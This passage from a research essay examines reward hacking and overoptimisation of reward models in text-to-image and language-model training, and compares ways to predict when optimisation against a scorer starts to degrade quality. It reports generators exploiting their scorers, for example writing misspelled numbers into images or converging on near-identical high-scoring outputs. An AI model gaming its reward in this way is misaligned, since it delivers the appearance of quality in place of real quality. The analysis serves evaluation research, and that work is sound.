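An attacker can move the pixels along g. In training, any part of g that the weights can't produce has no effect. Suppose the score would rise if one pixel became brighter and its neighbour darker, but the weights can only brighten or darken both together. Then Jᵀg is zero, and training doesn't use an exploit that an attacker would find in one step. Training also combines the gradients from many images, so a pattern that raises one image's score and lowers another's tends to cancel out. An attacker faces neither limit, and can choose 786,432 separate values for each colour image of 512 by 512 pixels.

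Still, generators can learn some fine patterns. Clark and colleagues also used their method to train a generator to produce adversarial examples. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) rewarded a generator for images that were hard to compress, and it learned to add high-frequency noise and sharp edges. A generator can probably learn to produce a texture that earns a reward on almost every image, but probably not a pattern tailored to one image.

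Black and colleagues also show why samples for a single prompt are a poor guide to what a generator can produce after training. Their original generator never drew a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that prompt alone would have had no success to reinforce. It improved because training on other animals and activities changed the same weights. An exploit could spread between prompts in the same way.

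An attack that can change each pixel by at most 2/255 would miss their best-known exploit however long it ran. They had LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, describe each picture, and scored the picture by how closely the description matched the prompt. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the image. One picture of turtles contained the words "sixx ttutttas". Such writing changes many pixels by far more than 2/255.

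Some attacks alter things the generator doesn't control. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) studies scorers that judge which of two images is more similar to a reference image, and its attack changes the reference. Changing the reference makes sense for testing a content filter, but a generator trained on such a scorer can change only its own image.

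Training can also go wrong in a way that no attack on the scorer could predict. Clark and colleagues found that their images improved at first, but that the generator eventually produced very similar high-scoring images every time. They call this reward hacking and see it as a sign of deficiencies in the scorer. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that the objective causes this. If one image has the highest score, a generator maximises its average score by always producing that image, even if the scorer is perfect. That argument seems right about variety, so a loss of variety alone doesn't show that a scorer has broken. The argument doesn't explain why individual images would become worse. A KL penalty limits the loss of variety, but *GARDO* (2025) points out that it can slow learning, because it ties the generator to a reference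 policy that usually isn't very good.

### Attacking and training against the same image scorer

No known study attacks several image scorers and then trains a generator against each of them until its images get worse. The closest match is by Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, although a closer one may exist. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2, a scorer based on human preferences, using a version of Clark and colleagues' method. During training, they measured how far the score fell when they moved the generator's images a small distance ρ in the worst direction:

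sharpness = average of [s(x) − s(x − ρ · g/‖g‖)]

This perturbation lowers the score, whereas an attacker wants to raise it. For a very small ρ the difference hardly matters, because the score changes by about ρ‖g‖ in either direction. Sharpness is then roughly the increase in score from a one-step attack.

When sharpness was higher, the images scored lower on the two other preference scorers used as the gold score, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. These measurements seem to come from successive points in a single training run, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other. The experiment also tested only one scorer, HPSv2, so it can't show that sharper scorers break sooner. PickScore and ImageReward may also share some of HPSv2's mistakes.

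Kim and Sim say in a footnote that a single step correlated better with image quality than perturbations of several steps. If only the scorer's weakness to attack mattered, the stronger attack should have correlated better. One explanation is that further steps lead to pixel patterns that the generator can't produce, although measurements from longer searches may also be noisier.

Kim and Sim also changed the training so that each image was scored after a small harmful perturbation, and perturbed the generator's weights in a similar way. With one training method, ordinary fine-tuning had lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, while fine-tuning with the perturbations raised it to 21.53. But the HPSv2 score that the generator was trained on also rose, from 24.93 to 32.02. The perturbations may therefore have made training more effective in general, rather than only preventing the generator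 from exploiting HPSv2. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but acknowledge that this was too few for firm conclusions.

Scorers can be tested on outputs a generator could produce without running a search. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing an image without visible flaws with one that had the kind of flaws image generators produce, such as duplicated limbs. They checked which image each scorer scored higher, and separately trained a generator against three of the scorers for about 3,000 steps each.

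| Scorer | Preferred the clean image | Tie | Preferred the flawed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS, a human-preference scorer | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| GDino, an object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM, a scorer of how well images match prompts | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS preferred the flawed image almost half the time, and the run against it was the one in which the quality measures began to collapse, shortly after step 1,200. So the scorer that most often preferred flaws the generator could produce also seems to have failed first, though with three scorers this would happen by chance one time in three. The other two runs also produced distorted images, which suggests that a scorer can lead to distortion without preferring flaws. If it gives clean and flawed images the same score, as GDino and ORM usually did, training does nothing to discourage the flaws.

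## Do other measurements predict the turning point better?

A short best-of-n run with gold scores is probably the best predictor, because it measures the start of the same curve that later turns down. Validation loss, benchmark accuracy and the spread of a scorer's scores are easier to obtain, but the evidence links them to how good a generator becomes or how fast it improves, and hardly at all to when it peaks. No known study has compared any of these measurements with attacks on the same scorers.

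### Validation loss

A reward model's validation loss measures how badly it predicts preferences on pairs held back from training. Developers calculate it anyway, so using it requires no extra work. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two proxy reward models with equal loss would be equally robust to optimisation, even if they differed in size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

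*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that the losses of its 44-million-parameter reward models did not predict which of them best-of-n would overoptimise. The models differed only in their random seed, which changed the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data. Their losses were close together, and the test went up to 12,500 answers, or about 8.4 nats.

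The two findings are compatible. Gao and colleagues' proxies differed up to a thousandfold in size, so almost any measure of quality would separate the best from the worst, but among near-identical models, small differences in loss may be mostly noise. The second finding is also less firm than it looks, because a reward model that shows no overoptimisation by 8.4 nats may reach its turning point later. The experimenters found overoptimisation hard to observe at these budgets unless they mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs.

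A more basic reason to expect loss and accuracy to miss turning points is that exploits can be rare in validation sets. For the earlier toy scorer, one answer in 1,000 is an exploit with a gold score of −2, so about four pairs in a validation set of 2,000 would include one. If the scorer got all four wrong, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is well below the sampling error of about one point. Yet exploits this rare still make the gold score peak at n = 70.

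### Benchmark accuracy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the final generator. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served as the gold score for the other nine. This gave 90 combinations of proxy and gold score from only ten sets of optimised outputs, so the 90 results are not independent.

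Wen and colleagues measured success as the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising directly against the gold model. The rank correlation between this measure and accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.) They call the relationship weak, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. The PPO figure is also rough, because the correlation without a penalty was 0.48 in a later comparison of KL penalties that used the same reward models.

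How well accuracy predicted the result depended on the test pairs. The most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO optimises harder, so the scorer needs to be right about better answers. Testing each scorer on five answers per prompt instead of two also helped slightly, raising the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67.

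They also looked at the degree of overoptimisation, which they define as the gold score gained per point of proxy score. If the scorer's errors are independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy determines this ratio. Wen and colleagues calculated it numerically, but it has a simple form:

gold gain ÷ proxy gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

At 75% accuracy, each point of proxy score gives 0.50 points of gold score, and at 90% it gives 0.90. But a scorer with only this kind of noise has no turning point, so the formula can't predict one however precisely someone measures accuracy.

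In the experiments, some reward models fell well away from the predicted line. When the model trained on clean labels was the gold score, the gold score hardly fell at any n up to 1,280. When a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped was the gold score, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. (The KL values in these charts use base-2 logarithms, so best-of-1,280 counts as 9.3 instead of 6.2 nats.)

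The proxies were largely the same in both cases, so a turning point depends on the gold score as well as the scorer. No measurement of the scorer alone could have predicted both results, and an attack measures only the scorer unless someone gold-scores the outputs it finds.

### Why accuracy doesn't determine speed

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses their sizes. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores the same answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both may rank the answers perfectly, but the second model's scores are all close to their average, so each update barely favours the better answers.

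Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the proxy score over the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the training time needed to raise the gold score by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum, and training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues prove this by showing that low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

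They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter generator and a separate reward model as the gold score. Five proxies learned from different mixtures of the generator's own answers and answers from other models. A sixth was the gold model with its scores squeezed together, which kept the ranking perfect but left little variance. After rescaling all the rewards, Razin and colleagues compared each proxy's properties with the rise in gold score after one pass through the training prompts:

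| Measurement | Correlation with the rise in gold score |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the generator's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and both accuracies | 0.94 |

The negative correlations depend partly on the squeezed model, which had perfect accuracy by construction but still led to slow improvement in training, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. For the first couple of passes, training on some of the other proxies even worked better than training directly on the gold score.

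That advantage did not last. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies than under the gold model, and Razin and colleagues note that it may eventually fall. Variance therefore predicts early speed, and a scorer with high variance could reach its turning point in fewer steps simply because the generator moves faster. Anyone predicting turning points in steps should measure variance, which requires only samples from the reference policy and their proxy scores.

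Accuracy seems more relevant to what happens later. Razin and colleagues report that proxies with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the generator's own tended to cause reward hacking, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing accuracy on the generator's own answers. The difference may come from how each group made its reward models. Flipping labels at random probably makes a scorer worse on all kinds of answers, so the damage would show up on any reasonable test set. Changing where the training answers come from can leave a scorer good on some kinds of answers and poor on others.

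Reward variance also depends on the generator. When Razin and colleagues trained several generators with publicly available reward models, the best reward model differed between generators. One of these had the highest variance for every generator and raised the proxy score the most, but it was inaccurate, so the gold score did not improve as much as the proxy score.

### A short best-of-n run

For a best-of-n curve, an evaluator draws a pool of answers from the reference policy, has the gold judge score them all, and calculates how good the scorer's choices would be at each n. One pool is enough for the whole curve. If the N answers to a prompt are sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the expected gold score at n is

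Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × gold score of the i-th answer, for i from n to N

The fraction is the chance that the i-th answer is the highest-scoring one in a random group of n. With four answers and n = 2, for example, the top answer scores highest in half of the possible pairs, the second in a third and the third in a sixth.

The pool is also reusable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, drew 256 answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to each of 100 prompts and had GPT-4 score them, for $199.30. Testing another reward model only requires scoring the same 25,600 answers with it, whereas an attack requires a new search for every scorer.

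Chen and colleagues found best-of-n curves too noisy for ranking reward models, because at large n the result depends on a single answer per prompt. Curves for the second-best answer looked very different from those for the best. They propose a metric called RETA, which uses a larger group of answers:

RETA(η) = average gold score of the top share η by proxy score ÷ average gold score of all answers

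A RETA of 1 means that selection is no better than random. At η = 1/4, the ten reward models Chen and colleagues tested had values between 1.03 and 1.06, compared with 1.18 for selection by the gold judge. The model with the highest accuracy on held-out human preferences, 83.3%, had the second-lowest RETA. They suspect that its training data included the test set.

Keeping the top share η of answers is a condition of the kind described earlier, so it corresponds to −log η nats. RETA(1/4) therefore measures selection at only 1.4 nats, about the same as best-of-10. The toy scorer shows what this can miss:

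| Share kept | KL | Exploits among the answers kept | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.4 nats | 0.4% | 0.88 |
| 1/16 | 2.8 nats | 1.6% | 1.33 |
| 1/64 | 4.2 nats | 6.4% | 1.53 |
| 1/256 | 5.5 nats | 26% | 1.08 |

At η = 1/4, the exploits are almost invisible. The turning point appears only when η is much smaller, but then each prompt contributes just a few answers and the estimate becomes noisy again. Chen and colleagues plot RETA for a range of η, and for three of the ten reward models it started to fall as η approached zero. Those curves are more useful for predicting turning points than the single value at 1/4.

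As a check, they compared the answers each reward model selected with GPT-4's own answers, and the results agreed well with RETA. That check used the same pool, the same top quarter and a judge from the same family, so it supports the gold scores more than it supports any forecast about training. They did not train generators against the reward models, and left the link between RETA and RLHF to later work.

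A best-of-n run with gold scores is still the most direct alternative to an attack curve. An attack curve shows at most how common exploits are, while a best-of-n run also reflects the damage they do and the gains from ordinary selection. A short run may be enough, because Gao and colleagues' formula predicted results well even far beyond the data they used to choose it.

Long runs take a lot of compute, which is why the extrapolation matters. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, generating 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them with the proxy and gold models took about 700 GPU-hours.

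Best-of-n can also miss two kinds of problem. If an exploit appears once in a million answers, a pool of 25,600 has less than a 3% chance of containing one, but reinforcement learning might still find it. Best-of-n also cannot reveal a scorer that ranks answers well but gives scores whose sizes mislead or stall reinforcement learning. An attack could help with the first problem if it found rare exploits that the generator could also learn.

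### Fixed sets of exploits

An evaluator can test scorers on exploits that someone has already collected instead of searching for them. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a benchmark, RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of answers in 13 categories. Each pair contains a good answer and a "hacked" one with a specific flaw.

Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers for 784 of the pairs, which cover law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

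Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, but their results varied widely between categories. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B averaged 74.2% and RM-Mistral-7B averaged 71.0%. But GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the good answer in only 21.4% of the pairs in which the hacked answer dropped its caveats, while RM-Mistral-7B preferred it in at least 43.5% of the pairs in every category. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B could therefore reach its turning point first, despite its better average, if the generator can easily learn to drop caveats. The category may not matter if the generator rarely gives legal advice.

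Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models. The last layer of a reward model multiplies its internal representation of an answer by a fixed vector to produce the score. The researchers estimated which directions in that representation separated hacked answers from good ones when the model had been fooled, then removed those directions from the vector. This raised the preference for good answers by an average of 21.1 percentage points in the targeted categories.

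They did not train a generator against the original or repaired models, or use them for best-of-n, so it is unknown whether a higher score on RewardHackBench means a later turning point. The 202 image pairs described earlier have slightly better support, because Hong, Kao and colleagues also trained a generator against three of the scorers.

The table compares what each measurement requires with the training or selection results that researchers have checked it against.

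| Measurement | What it requires | Checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Held-out preference pairs | Whether best-of-n overoptimised near-identical reward models |
| Accuracy | Labelled pairs | Final gold score, with ten reward models |
| Reward variance | Samples from the reference policy | Early rise in gold score, with six reward models |
| Best-of-n with gold scores | One gold-scored pool for all scorers | Gold score at larger n |
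| Fixed set of exploits | Existing pairs | Almost nothing |
| Attack-success curve | A new search for each scorer | A few training runs, with too few scorers to test a forecast |

### A decisive test

To settle whether attack results improve predictions of the turning point, experimenters could make the predictions twice, first from the measurements that are easier to collect and then from those measurements plus attack results. Both predictions would be for scorers that the experimenters had not used to fit the prediction formula. Attacks would be worth running only if the second predictions were clearly more accurate.

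The experiment would need about 50 scorers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between attack results and turning points, after controlling for three predictors that take less compute. The scorers should differ in size, training data, label noise and hardening, with perhaps two random seeds for each combination. Fifty seeds of one model would not be a substitute, because they might all turn at nearly the same point. Liu and colleagues' edit could add closely matched pairs with little compute, since it changes only the last layer.

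Every run would start from the same reference policy and use the same prompts and training settings, with little or no KL penalty. Before training, the experimenters would record each scorer's validation loss, accuracy on the policy's own answers and reward variance. They would also plot each scorer's best-of-n curve from a shared pool of gold-scored answers.

The experimenters would then attack each scorer in at least two ways. One attack would edit existing bad answers, and the other would use an attacker that starts from the reference policy and is trained with a KL penalty. They would record success after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries to see whether the early part of the curve predicts the turning point better than the end. They would also gold-score the successful outputs and record their surprisal, and they should define success in advance.

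During training, they would measure the gold score, KL divergence and step count at regular intervals. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest gold score would give a poor estimate of the turning point, because the curve is nearly flat there. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score stays within 1% of its peak from 19% below the turning-point KL to 21% above it. Fitting a curve to the whole run would be more reliable, and repeating some runs with different seeds would show how much of the remaining variation is due to chance. Adding a second gold judge would show whether the predictions still hold under a different measure of quality.

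In some runs, the gold score will not start to fall before the budget runs out. A suitable measure of success is therefore the share of scorer pairs that a prediction puts in the right order, leaving out pairs in which neither run reached a turning point. Guessing would get half of these right. For runs that did reach a turning point, the experimenters could also compare the predicted KL with the measured one. They should hold out both seeds of a combination together, because otherwise a formula could do well just by being fitted to a scorer that differs from the test scorer only in its seed.

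The comparison also has to account for computation. At the speeds that Tamber and colleagues reported, one training run against each of 50 scorers would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, and one kind of attack on all of them about 1,200. The prediction without attacks should get the same 1,200 GPU-hours for a larger best-of-n pool. Otherwise, an improvement from adding attacks might show only that more computation helps. If attacks do improve the prediction, they should help most with scorers whose exploits are too rare to appear in that larger pool but can still be found by training.
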